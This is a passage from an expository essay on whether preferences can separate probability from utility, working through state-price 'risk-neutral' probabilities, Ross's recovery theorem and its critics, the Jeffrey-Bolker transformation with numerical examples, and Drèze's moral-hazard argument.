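If Clara lives in Boston, there is an obvious case for treating the dollar as the constant currency. Her rent and groceries cost the same number of dollars whatever happens to the yen, so a dollar is worth the same to her in all three states. By the same argument, the yen is the constant currency for a woman in Osaka. If the two women have exactly the same preferences among bets, they would choose the same bets on the exchange rate even though Clara thinks rates of 100 and 150 equally likely and the woman in Osaka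 thinks 100 more likely.

Suppose a third woman with the same preferences divides her year between the two cities, and a basket of one dollar and 125 yen keeps its value for her. The basket is worth $2.25, $2.00 or $1.83, depending on the exchange rate, so her probabilities are 0.370, 0.329 and 0.301. Even in Boston the dollar's value may not be quite constant, since imports cost more when it falls. Schervish and colleagues say only that it is sometimes clear what to treat as constant, and that in many cases there are several possible choices.

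Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, holds that the choice of probability distribution is a convention. Multiplying each state's probability by a factor and dividing its utilities by the same factor leaves every preference unchanged, so, he argues, no choice among acts could refute the assumption that a constant act has the same utility in every state. The Tokyo interviewer's probabilities result when the factor for each state is proportional to the dollar value of a yen in that state.

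Clara may still have a definite opinion about the exchange rate. Karni himself regards beliefs as measurable features of a person's mind, but he complains that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities describe them. The argument from Clara's rent doesn't answer that complaint, because it relies on facts about how she lives and uses her money that her bets on the exchange rate don't reveal. So Karni seems right that the bets leave the choice of currency to convention, even if one currency is in fact closer to constant in value for Clara. Schervish and colleagues would instead determine her probabilities from her preferences among hypothetical acts, without assuming that any prize is constant in value.

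Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an agent's bets leave her beliefs almost entirely open but settle most of what decision theorists usually want to know about her desires. Both interviewers, for example, would say that Clara values $20 twice as much as $10 in every state and is neutral towards risk. But they would disagree about whether $10 is worth more to her at a rate of 150 than at a rate of 100. The New York interviewer would say it is worth the same at both rates, and the Tokyo interviewer would say it is worth 50% more at 150.

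## Market prices: is a crash expected or feared?

Investors can protect themselves against a stock market crash by buying options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, points out that the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, imply a higher probability of a 25% fall in one month than past returns do. Investors may think a crash is more likely than history suggests, or they may think it no more likely but pay more for protection because they would badly need the money if a crash came. Clara's bets on the exchange rate left the same doubt about her beliefs.

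### The price of a dollar in a slump

Suppose the economy is booming. Next year will bring another boom with probability 0.9 or a slump with probability 0.1, and a dollar will be worth three times as much to investors in a slump, when many of them have lost money or work. A *state price* is the price today of a contract that pays one dollar in a given state and nothing otherwise. Investors will buy such contracts until one more is no longer worth its price to them. If a dollar is worth 1 in a boom, whether now or next year, that happens when

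state price = δ × probability of the state × value of a dollar in that state,

where δ is a discount for having to wait. Let δ be 0.8, which is steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. The contract for a boom then costs 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = $0.72, and the contract for a slump costs 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = $0.24. Whoever buys both will have a dollar in either case, so a riskless dollar next year costs $0.96.

Dividing each state price by this total gives 0.75 and 0.25. Economists call these *risk-neutral probabilities* because an investor who valued a dollar equally in both states would think the prices fair only if the two states had these probabilities.

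| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of a dollar | 1 | 3 |
| State price | $0.72 | $0.24 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |

This rescales each state by a different factor, 2.5 for the slump and 0.83 for the boom, after which a dollar is worth 1.2 in both. The investors in the example agree about the odds, but in a real market they don't, so economists usually imagine a single representative investor whose choices would produce the observed prices. "The market's forecast" means that investor's beliefs.

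### Pricing without knowing the odds

Suppose a share will be worth $110 after a boom and $70 after a slump. At these state prices, it costs 110 × 0.72 + 70 × 0.24 = $96 today. An option to sell the share for $90 next year will be worth $20 in a slump and nothing in a boom, so its price today is 20 × 0.24 = $4.80. A trader can calculate this without estimating the chance of a slump, because the prices of the share and of a riskless dollar determine both state prices.

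She can also build a copy of the option. She pays $52.80 for a riskless $55 next year, then borrows half a share and sells it for $48, so the copy costs her $4.80. Next year she must buy back the half share to return it, which takes the whole $55 in a boom but only $35 in a slump, leaving her $20. If anybody offered $6 for the option, she could sell it, build the copy and keep $1.20 without risk. Competition for such riskless profits, known as *arbitrage*, holds the price at $4.80.

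All these prices would be the same if a slump had a probability of 0.25 and a dollar were worth the same in both states, but the share's expected return would be different. If the probability of a slump is 0.1, the share's expected value next year is $106, a return of 10.4%, compared with 4.2% on a riskless investment. If the probability is 0.25, the expected value is $100, and the expected return is the same as on the riskless investment.

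A real index can end the year at thousands of levels, but the state price for each one can still be worked out from option prices. Suppose a trader buys two options, one to buy the index at 99 and one to buy it at 101, and sells two options to buy it at 100. If the index moves in whole points, this combination pays $1 if the index ends at 100 and nothing otherwise, so its cost is the state price for 100.

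### Ross's recovery theorem

Economists had generally separated the two factors by using historical returns or by assuming a particular utility function for investors. Ross proved that under certain conditions state prices are enough to separate them. He assumes that there are finitely many states, that the economy can eventually get from any state to any other, that there is no arbitrage, and that the prices attached to each move between states stay the same from year to year. His crucial assumption is *transition independence*, which means that a dollar has a fixed value in each state, however the economy got there, and that investors value a dollar next year, relative to a dollar now, at the ratio of the two states' values multiplied by a constant δ.

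The method also needs the state prices that would hold during a slump. Nobody can observe those in a boom, but contracts running for two years imply them. Suppose that in a slump a dollar in next year's boom would cost $0.08 and a dollar in next year's slump $0.56. Let k be the unknown number of times by which a dollar is worth more in a slump than in a boom. After a boom, the probabilities of a boom and a slump are then 0.72/δ and 0.24/(δk). After a slump, they are 0.08k/δ and 0.56/δ. Each pair must sum to 1, so

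0.72 + 0.24/k = δ and 0.08k + 0.56 = δ.

Together these give k² − 2k − 3 = 0, so k is 3 or −1. A dollar can't have a negative value, so k is 3, δ is 0.8, and the probability of a slump after a boom is 0.24/(0.8 × 3) = 0.1. Ross proves that there is exactly one positive solution for any number of states.

Each price is the product of a probability and the value of a dollar, so separating the two takes extra information, which comes from interest rates. A riskless dollar next year costs $0.96 in a boom but only $0.64 in a slump, because people who are short of money now will pay less for money later. Actual interest rates don't swing that far, but they must vary for the method to detect any difference in the value of a dollar. Ross proves that if the riskless rate is the same in every state, the method returns the risk-neutral probabilities.

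Ross applied the method to S&P 500 options for 27 April 2011, dividing the possible levels of the index into eleven ranges. A contract paying one dollar only if the index was more than about 32% lower after six months cost 2.3 cents. The recovered probability of such a fall was 1.2%, compared with 0.08% in simulations based on returns from 1960 to 2010. As a fraction of a dollar, the price was almost thirty times the historical probability. Ross attributed a factor of fifteen to investors thinking a crash more likely than the simulations implied, and a factor of only about two to money being worth more after a crash.

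Ross presented this as an illustration, and the estimate was sensitive to the frequency of the data. Quarterly data gave a δ of 1.0018, which would mean that investors preferred to wait for their money, while monthly data gave 0.9977.

### When slumps leave lasting damage

*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2016) argues that the method finds investors' beliefs only in a special case. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose that a boom raises consumption by a fixed percentage, a slump lowers it by a fixed percentage, both changes are permanent, and the probability of a slump is 0.1 every year. Whichever state the economy is in now, a dollar next year will then be worth three times as much after a slump as after a boom, and the state prices will be $0.72 for a boom and $0.24 for a slump. Because the riskless rate never changes, Ross's method puts the probability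 of a slump at 0.25 instead of 0.1, treating all of the investors' fear of a slump as expectation.

Transition independence fails here because the value of a dollar depends on how many slumps there have been, not just on whether there is one now. Borovička and colleagues consider the ratio of the recovered probability to the true one, which is 2.5 for a slump and 0.83 for a boom. The product of these ratios over the years is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. The method finds the true probabilities only if the ratio is always 1. We can't tell from state prices whether it is, because the ratios are another rescaling between states.

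Even when no damage is lasting and consumption always returns to its trend, the method can fail if investors have *recursive* preferences, under which bad news about later years makes next year worse for them even before their consumption falls. QuantEcon's online lecture *Misspecified recovery* tests the method on an artificial economy that moves between recession, normal times and expansion. The method finds the true probabilities exactly when investors have ordinary preferences, but overestimates the probability of recessions when they have recursive preferences and a high aversion to risk. The error grows with their risk aversion.

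Ross recognized part of this difficulty. He shows that infinitely many solutions fit the prices if consumption can grow without limit and its growth doesn't depend on its current level. He suggests cutting off the extreme states, but this amounts to assuming that a dollar is worth the same in all states beyond the cut, which are the states that matter most for a crash.

### Tests against later returns

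Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem Work Empirically?*, compared recovered probabilities with later S&P 500 returns. For each month, they recovered a distribution of possible returns and noted the percentile at which the actual return fell. If the distributions are right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many months. Slides for a preliminary version of the paper give results for 223 months. If the distributions were right, the chance of a spread as uneven as the one observed would be between 0.1% and 1.8% for four variants of Ross's method, 70% for a method that assumed a fixed degree of risk aversion, and 29% for distributions based on the previous five years of returns. The published paper adds that the recovered distributions fail to predict returns or their variance, and that economically reasonable constraints make the results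 worse.

These tests also assume that investors' beliefs were accurate. Ross set out to recover the market's forecast, and a bad forecast would fail the test even if the method had recovered it perfectly. We also can't learn much about crashes from 223 months of data, because an event with a monthly probability of one in a thousand would probably not occur in that time.

Other results are mixed. *An Empirical Implementation of the Ross Recovery Theorem as a Prediction Device* (2021) found that from 2000 to 2012, investors would have done better timing their trades by recovered probabilities than by risk-neutral ones. This suggests that the method adds some information, but not that its probabilities are right. Mu (2025), in *Ross Recovery Theorem, Risk-Free Rates, and Risk-Neutral Returns*, also used S&P 500 options and found that the method adds little.

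Some economists have changed the assumptions instead. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that prices follow the same pattern every year, but its method needs prices for more future dates than there are states, or unknowns in a formula for the value of a dollar. Horvath's method in *Arbitrage-Based Recovery* (2021) needs prices for only one date, and he reports evidence from 25 years of options data that it gives correct probabilities a month ahead.

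*The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) describes an approach by Martin and Shi, who convert risk-neutral crash probabilities into real ones for any given level of risk aversion. In the example, somebody who assumes a dollar is worth three times as much in a slump divides 0.25 by 3 and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, which gives a crash probability of 0.1. Assuming it is worth twice as much gives 0.14. The prices are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the assumption about risk aversion. Ross notes that estimates of investors' risk aversion range from 2 or 3 to 500, depending on the model and the data.

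### What the historical record adds

Past slumps can be counted without knowing what money was worth during them. A century should contain about ten slumps if their probability is 0.1 and about twenty-five if it is 0.25, so the two descriptions of the market imply different numbers of slumps even though they give the same prices. Once the frequency is known, dividing price by probability gives the value of a dollar. If the probability of a slump is 0.1, that value is 0.24/0.1 = 2.4 in a slump and 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 in a boom, so a dollar is worth three times as much in a slump. According to *Equivalent Behavioural Martingale Measure* (2026), studies of risk aversion based on options typically compare the two distributions in this way.

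The calculation assumes that investors' beliefs are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. That is plausible for ordinary slumps, which investors have seen often, but much less so for crashes. Ross's historical figure of 0.08% comes from four cases in 5,000 simulated half-years, made by drawing months at random from the record. Drawing months separately breaks up runs of bad ones, so the figure is probably too low. The S&P 500 lost more than 40% in the six months to the end of February 2009, within the period he drew from.

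A longer record would help, but some economists think the disasters investors have in mind may never have happened in the market where they trade. Ross cites Thomas Rietz's suggestion that a large but unobserved probability of catastrophe could explain why American shares have earned so much more than bonds. If so, the record does not include the event whose probability is in dispute.

### Does this make the two inseparable?

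In an online discussion of Abram Demski's essay on exchanging probability for utility, one participant cited risk-neutral probabilities as a compelling reason to think the two cannot be separated. Traders use these probabilities every day, and mathematically they are as valid as any others.

For many purposes, such as pricing an option, the product is all a person needs. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2012 that policymakers would also do better to base their outlooks on risk-neutral probabilities. These give extra weight to states in which money is scarce, which a policymaker may well want.

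But the product is enough only for people who value money in each state as the market does. For a pensioner with a secure income, a dollar may be worth as much in a slump as in a boom. She could sell a contract that pays $1 in a slump for $0.24 and invest the money safely, which would give her 25 cents next year. If the probability of a slump is 0.1, she will pay out 10 cents on average and keep 15. If it is 0.25, she will keep nothing on average. She can't learn the probability from the prices, but she needs it to decide whether the contract is worth selling.

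## Two roads: what Jeffrey's theory allows to be exchanged

Rescaling between states can't be detected if an agent chooses only among bets, tickets and options, because she never has to rank the states themselves. Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, Anna can prefer a dry spring to a flood, as well as one bet to another. Her preferences between states rule out rescaling between them, but still allow a different exchange of probability for value.

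### Ranking news instead of bets

Jeffrey doesn't separate acts, states and consequences. He treats them all as *propositions*, and we can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "I accept the bet" is a proposition, and so is "the river floods". The *desirability* of a proposition, written V, measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If A can come true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other, then

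V(A) = [P(A₁)V(A₁) + P(A₂)V(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)].

The desirability of A is the expected utility given that A is true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the formula to the refreshing swim with friends, which Savage counted as a consequence. Suppose the swimmer thinks she has a one in ten chance of getting cramp, and a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it. The desirability of swimming is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But the −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave the theory its axioms in the 1960s, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way. Jeffrey's agent therefore never reaches a final consequence whose value doesn't depend on her beliefs.

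Jeffrey's agent also never has to rank anything she considers impossible. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats this as a major advantage over Savage, whose agent must have an opinion about an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with ordinary logical words such as "or" and "not", without changing the probabilities she already gives them. She doesn't have to imagine, as in Broome's example, that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Similarly, Mr Smith wouldn't have to consider a failed operation that leaves his wife alive.

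### Averaging and impartiality

Suppose Marta is waiting for a letter that will offer her a job in Paris, offer her a job in Rome, or reject her. She slightly prefers Paris to Rome, and much prefers either to rejection. Bolker's *averaging* condition requires that if A and B exclude each other and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, justify the condition on the grounds that a proposition shouldn't be better, or worse, than all the ways it can come true.

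Now suppose somebody has seen the letter and offers Marta a hint. She would rather hear "it's Rome or a rejection" than "it's Paris or a rejection", although she prefers Paris to Rome. This makes sense if she thinks Rome much more probable than Paris, because the hint about Rome then leaves her a good chance of a job. If she thought the three letters equally likely, she would have to prefer the hint that mentions Paris. Her preferences therefore rule out equal probabilities, which Anna's bets on the river could never do. (The example adapts an abstract one by Vladimir Nesov.)

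*Impartiality*, Bolker's other distinctive condition, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose the job in Rome could be in a northern office or a southern one, and Marta doesn't mind which. She thinks the two equally likely if she is indifferent between "north or a rejection" and "south or a rejection". If she thought one office likelier, she would prefer the hint that mentions it, because that hint makes a rejection less probable. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whatever third proposition replaces the rejection, as long as she is not indifferent between that proposition and the two offices.

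The condition plays the same role as Savage's P4, which requires that changing the prizes in a pair of bets not change which event comes out as more probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that the only explanation of the test presupposes that desirabilities average by probability, which the axioms are supposed to establish, but he adds that P4 has exactly the same problem. More important here, Savage's test can compare any two events, because the agent may put any prize on either, whereas Bolker's works only for propositions that the agent finds equally desirable.

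Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and also satisfy averaging and impartiality, then some probability and desirability reproduce them. Averaging alone is not enough. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging guarantees, for each level of desirability x, a quantity that adds up over exclusive propositions and is zero for exactly the propositions at that level. Impartiality ensures that all these quantities have the form xP − Q, with the same P and Q for every x. P is the probability, and Q is the product of probability and desirability.

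### One number to choose

Suppose Marta's probabilities and desirabilities are those in the first two rows of this table.

| | Paris | Rome | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Desirability V | 10 | 8 | −12.5 |
| Product Q = PV | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| Probability if c = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Desirability if c = 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.7 | −33.3 |
| Probability if c = −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
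| Desirability if c = −0.05 | 20 | 13.3 | −7.7 |

When propositions exclude each other, their probabilities add up. So do their products of probability and desirability, because multiplying the formula for V(A) by P(A) gives Q(A) = Q(A₁) + Q(A₂). "Rome or a rejection" has a probability of 0.9 and a product of 4 − 5 = −1, so its desirability is −1/0.9, or about −1.1. "Paris or a rejection" has a desirability of (1 − 5)/0.5 = −8, which is why Marta prefers the hint "Rome or a rejection".

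The three products add up to 0, so the certain proposition, "Paris, Rome or a rejection", has a desirability of 0. We can always arrange this by choosing where the scale starts. A positive desirability then means good news, compared with learning nothing. Now choose a number c and let

P′ = P + cQ = P(1 + cV) and V′ = V/(1 + cV).

P′ adds up over exclusive propositions because P and Q do. The certain proposition still has probability 1, since its product is 0. If 1 + cV is positive for every proposition, no probability becomes negative, and V′ rises whenever V rises, so every preference stays the same. The product is also unchanged, because P′V′ = PV. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, once the certain proposition has desirability 0, every other representation of the same preferences comes from some such c, apart from a change in the unit of desirability. The change from P and V to P′ and V′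 is called the *Jeffrey-Bolker transformation*.

With c = 0.05, Marta is confident she will get a job but would find a rejection devastating. With c = −0.05, she expects to be rejected and would mind much less. We can't distinguish these two versions of Marta from each other, or from the original, by asking which news she would rather have.

An observer who rescales between states may choose a separate factor for each state. In Jeffrey's theory the factor is 1 + cV, where V is the proposition's desirability, so the observer chooses only c. Two equally desirable propositions get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for any c.

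For Marta, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.08, because 1 + cV must be positive for both Paris and the rejection. Within these limits, the probability of a rejection can be almost anything from 0 to 0.9. Yet Rome is always at least four and a half times as probable as Paris, because the two are almost equally desirable and their factors, 1 + cV, never differ by much. So her preferences determine some of her beliefs fairly well but barely constrain others.

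Steele and Stefánsson point out that two representations of the same preferences can differ even on which of two propositions is more probable. Rome is more probable than a rejection when c is 0.05 and less probable when c is −0.05. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a difference is unavoidable. Bolker's propositions can be divided endlessly, and two different probability functions over such propositions always rank some pair differently.

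### Versions by Nesov and Garrabrant

Nesov arrived at the transformation in 2009 by treating value as a second probability distribution. He adds a constant to make all utilities positive, multiplies them by their probabilities, and scales the products to sum to 1. Adding 20 to Marta's desirabilities gives 30, 28 and 7.5. Multiplying by her probabilities gives 3, 14 and 3, and dividing by their total of 20 gives 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. These are her transformed probabilities with c = 0.05. A distribution that Nesov constructed to measure value can therefore serve as her probability distribution, if her desirabilities are changed to match. He concluded that nothing makes P inherently a matter of knowledge, and that choosing a probability distribution is half the problem of specifying an agent's preferences.

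Scott Garrabrant's version, which Abram Demski wrote up in his essay, shows the limits on c geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow from a common starting point, with its probability as the horizontal distance and its product as the height. Joining two exclusive propositions with "or" places their arrows end to end. The steeper of two upward arrows is the better news. Changing c slides the tip of every arrow sideways in proportion to its height. This keeps the arrows in the same order of steepness as long as none reaches the vertical, where its probability would be zero.

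The arrows can hardly move if some point almost straight up and others almost straight down. Suppose Marta also considers two very improbable propositions, with desirabilities of 1,000 and −1,000. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of a rejection between 0.395 and 0.405. If desirability has no limit in either direction, any positive c makes 1 + cV negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c does so for some sufficiently good one. So c must be 0, and the agent's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely.

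Savage's theory excludes agents with unlimited utilities. If it allowed them, somebody could build a gamble from prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize would add 1 to the gamble's expected value, which would therefore be infinite. In Jeffrey's theory nobody can assign probabilities to prizes at will, so unlimited desirabilities are harmless if the extreme propositions are improbable enough.

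Broome finds no clear account of what preferences of this kind would look like, so it is hard to tell whether real people have them. An agent whose desirabilities are unlimited in both directions cannot have a best or worst proposition, but the same is true of many other agents. An unlimited scale also doesn't imply extreme feelings. For example, if an agent's desirabilities approach 10 without reaching it, setting c to −0.1 turns them into desirabilities with no upper limit without changing her preferences.

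### Demski's two worlds

Demski illustrates the transformation's effect on a choice with a traveller at a fork in the road who doesn't know which of two equally probable worlds she is in. In L-world, the left road leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right road to bandits, worth −1. In R-world, the right road leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left road to a swamp, worth −0.5. In Jeffrey's theory, her own acts have probabilities too. Demski makes each road equally likely in each world, so each of the four cases has a probability of 0.25.

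He turns the whole diagram of arrows by 30 degrees. If we keep the certain proposition at 0 and the total probability at 1, this amounts to setting c to −0.577.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in L-world (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 2.37 |
| Right in L-world (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.63 |
| Left in R-world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | −0.39 |
| Right in R-world (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.70 |
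| Going left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.29 |
| Going right | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.572 | −0.22 |

The traveller still prefers to go left, and each world still has a probability of 0.5, because the good and bad cases within it balance and both worlds have a desirability of 0. But the road she takes is now evidence about which world she is in. The probability of L-world is 0.106/0.428, or about 0.25, given that she goes left, and about 0.69 given that she goes right.

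Demski had no intuitive account of what such a traveller might be thinking, but we can give one. Suppose a fair coin decides which world she is in. She agrees that the coin is fair, but she thinks she will probably find a swamp if she goes left and bandits if she goes right. She makes up for this pessimism by valuing success more and minding failure less. With a positive c, she would be an optimist who expected the coin to favour her whichever road she took.

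Rescaling between states would change the traveller's preferences. Suppose we give L-world a probability of 0.8 and R-world 0.2, and adjust the utilities in each to compensate. Going left is still worth 0.25 and going right −0.25, so Savage's theory allows the change. But reaching the city is now worth 0.625 and reaching the village 1.25, even though the traveller would rather learn that she will reach the city. Savage's agent never makes this comparison, because it is between taking one road in one world and taking the other road in the other world. Even a slight rescaling would break some indifference, since the two worlds are equally desirable and must therefore remain equally probable.

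The transformation preserves her choice only if she values a road by the news that taking it would bring. Valuing acts this way has a well-known fault as a rule for making decisions. Broome illustrates it with twins who must each act nicely or nastily without consulting the other. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. The twins think alike, so if one learns that she will be nice, that is good news about her sister. But her being nice doesn't cause her sister to be nice, and she gets more by being nasty whatever her sister does. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should therefore count only what her act would cause. Broome accepts the objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to action, but defends the theory as an account of which prospects are better.

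A change of c can change the decision of a traveller who reasons causally. Suppose the left road is worth 1 in L-world and −0.8 in R-world, the right road is worth −0.1 in both, and all four cases are again equally probable. The left road then has an expected value of 0.1 and the right road −0.1, so she goes left. With c = 1, the left road is worth 0.5 in L-world and −4 in R-world, the right road is worth about −0.11 in both, and L-world has a probability of 0.725. A traveller who judges each road by what taking it would indicate about the world still goes left. One who reasons causally uses the same probability of L-world for both roads. For her the left road is worth 0.725 × 0.5 − 0.275 × 4 ≈ −0.74, which is less than −0.11, so she goes right. If we know that an agent reasons causally, then, we can learn something about c from her choices.

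### Does Savage rule it out by fiat?

Demski acknowledges that the transformation is impossible under Savage's axioms, but he thinks excluding it this way is cheating. For example, an interviewer could ask Marta to compare a job in Rome with a spin of a wheel that brings Paris if it stops in a marked share and a rejection otherwise. She is indifferent when the share is (8 + 12.5)/(10 + 12.5), or 0.91, with her original numbers, and when it is 0.98 with c = 0.05, so a single answer would settle c. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey likewise attributed the uniqueness of other theories to their reliance on preferences among gambles with arbitrary probabilities, including gambles that the agent considers impossible. The wheel is such a gamble, since no employer is going to decide by spinning one, and Marta may have no preference about it.

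Real bets on a real wheel don't supply the missing information. If Marta's c is 0.05, she also thinks the wheel is somewhat more likely to stop in her favour when she has a bet on it. The interviewer can rule this out only by making an assumption about her beliefs, namely that she thinks her bet doesn't affect the wheel.

One of Demski's readers asked why anybody should see more in the transformation than a neat mathematical trick. Another argued that we shouldn't expect to recover anything like a probability from a ranking alone, so calling one half of a ratio a probability proves little about probability. The discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contains the related point that deriving beliefs and desires from preferences, as a representation theorem does, doesn't make preferences more basic. We could equally well start from axioms for probability and desirability.

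One reader asked how the traveller's choice of road at the fork could be correlated with hidden facts about her world. Demski answered that the correlation is certainly weird but follows from Bolker's axioms, and that the probabilities of the two roads could be anything without changing the decision. Another reader objected that ordinary beliefs do constrain these probabilities. If the traveller thinks that the two worlds are equally likely and that her choice of road has no bearing on which one she is in, then going left in L-world must be exactly as probable as going left in R-world. Setting 0.25(1 + c) equal to 0.25(1 − 0.5c) gives c = 0, so one ordinary belief, which nearly everybody at a fork would hold, excludes every transformation in the example.

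Some philosophers would not assign probabilities to the two roads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi holds that it makes no sense for a person to have probabilities for her own present options, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue against him. If Levi is right, the traveller's pessimism can't be stated, because it consists in treating her own choice as evidence.

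Demski seems right that Savage obtains a unique probability by requiring preferences that people may not have. But it doesn't follow that probability and desirability mean nothing apart from each other, as his essay suggests. He admits that his own framework also requires a lot of the agent, who must be able to compare any two propositions, including ones she can do nothing about. Even in this framework, Marta's preferences show that she thinks Rome is far more likely than Paris. They leave only one number undetermined, and a modest amount of information about her beliefs would supply it.

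### Joyce's comparisons and Bradley's conditionals

Joyce proposes to use that information. He thinks Bolker's theorem is right not to deliver a unique probability, because conditions on preference alone can do so only if they are unreasonably strong. He objects to Savage's constant acts and to a theory of Peter Fishburn's that needs acts able to offset any event. One such act would have to leave a person indifferent between an asteroid that destroys all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999), the agent instead starts with two rankings of propositions, one by preference and one by likelihood. If both satisfy his axioms, the probability is unique, and the desirability is unique apart from its zero and unit.

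For Marta, even a rough comparison narrows the range of c. If she considers Rome likelier than a rejection, c must be greater than about −0.011. An exact comparison fixes c. Suppose she thinks a rejection is exactly as likely as a wheel stopping in a marked section that covers 40% of it, and nothing depends on the wheel. The wheel's result is then neither good nor bad news, so its probability is the same for every c, while the probability of a rejection is 0.4 only if c = 0. An exact comparison of any two propositions that differ in desirability would also fix c, because the ratio of their probabilities either always rises or always falls as c increases.

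Anyone who thinks that only preferences can reveal beliefs will conclude that Joyce has given up the project. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this attitude may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey. But few people would find it strange to ask Marta which letter she expects. Joyce thinks it is "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. If he is right, Marta's answer is as good a starting point as her preferences.

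Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, obtains the same uniqueness from preferences alone by giving the agent more to rank. He adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". Where exactly one of X₁ and X₂ must be true, he gives the prospect "if X₁ then Y₁, and if X₂ then Y₂" the value

P(X₁)V(X₁ and Y₁) + P(X₂)V(X₂ and Y₂).

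This resembles Savage's formula, but the value of Y₁ may depend on whether X₁ is true, so Bradley needs no prize that keeps its value in every state. A condition and its result must also be compatible, so his agent never has to consider a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg.

The traveller compares two prospects. The plan is "if this is L-world I go left, and if it is R-world I go right". The hint is "either this is L-world and I go left, or it is R-world and I go right". With her original numbers, the plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and so is the hint, so she is indifferent. With c = −0.577, the plan is worth 0.5 × 2.37 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 1.53, but the hint is worth only 1.32. The pessimistic traveller prefers the plan because it leaves each world at a probability of 0.5, whereas given the hint, she is probably in R-world, where success is worth less.

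This test depends on how she understands the word "if". Logicians often take "if A then B" to mean only that A is false or B is true. On that reading, the plan and the hint are the same proposition, so they must have the same desirability whatever c is. Bradley therefore adopts Adams' Thesis, on which the degree of belief in "if X then Y" should equal the probability of Y given X. Proofs by David Lewis and others show that this is inconsistent with treating conditionals as ordinary propositions that obey the usual logic and the laws of probability. Many philosophers have rejected Adams' Thesis for that reason. Bradley keeps it because he thinks it fits how people reason with conditionals, and he gives up the usual logic for them instead. An observer can learn something about the pessimistic traveller's probabilities from her preference for the plan only if she understands "if" in Bradley's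 way.

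## A fire that can be prevented: what evidence beyond bets reveals

Anna can't stop the river from rising, and Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation. When a person can change the probability of the event she is betting on, her choices reveal more, including, under certain assumptions, the probability itself.

Suppose Ruth is insuring her house for a year. She gives a fire a probability of 0.1, and a pound is worth 1 to her whether or not there is a fire, so she will pay up to 10p for each pound of cover. Her choice of policy fits equally well with a probability of 0.5, if a pound is worth only 0.2 to her after a fire and 1.8 otherwise. In both cases, multiplying the probability by the value of a pound gives 0.1 for a fire and 0.9 for no fire.

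Ruth can also have her wiring repaired, which she thinks would cut the probability of a fire from 0.10 to 0.05. Suppose an observer rescales between states, with a factor k for the probability of a fire and m for that of no fire. If the repair doesn't change what money is worth to Ruth in either state, k and m must be the same with the repair as without it. The probabilities must also sum to 1 in both cases, so

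0.10k + 0.90m = 1 and 0.05k + 0.95m = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives k = m, and both must then be 1. The rival description has k = 5 and m = 5/9. Under that description, the probabilities of fire and no fire with the repair would be 0.25 and 0.53, which add up to only 0.78.

Jacques Drèze, the economist who published Aumann's letter, worked out the main idea of this solution in 1961. Economists call situations like Ruth's *moral hazard*, because a person with insurance may take less care.

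### What the observer has to see

The observer doesn't need to know how much the repair helps, but he does need to see Ruth choose whether to have it. If he saw only her choices of policy with the old wiring and, separately, her choices with the new wiring, he could rescale each set by different factors.

Suppose Ruth is indifferent between package A, which leaves the wiring alone, and package B, which repairs it. Each includes its own insurance policy. The observer finds that if he adds £100 to A's payout after a fire, he must add £200 to B's to keep her indifferent. If he instead adds £95 to A's payout in a year without a fire, he must add £90 to B's.

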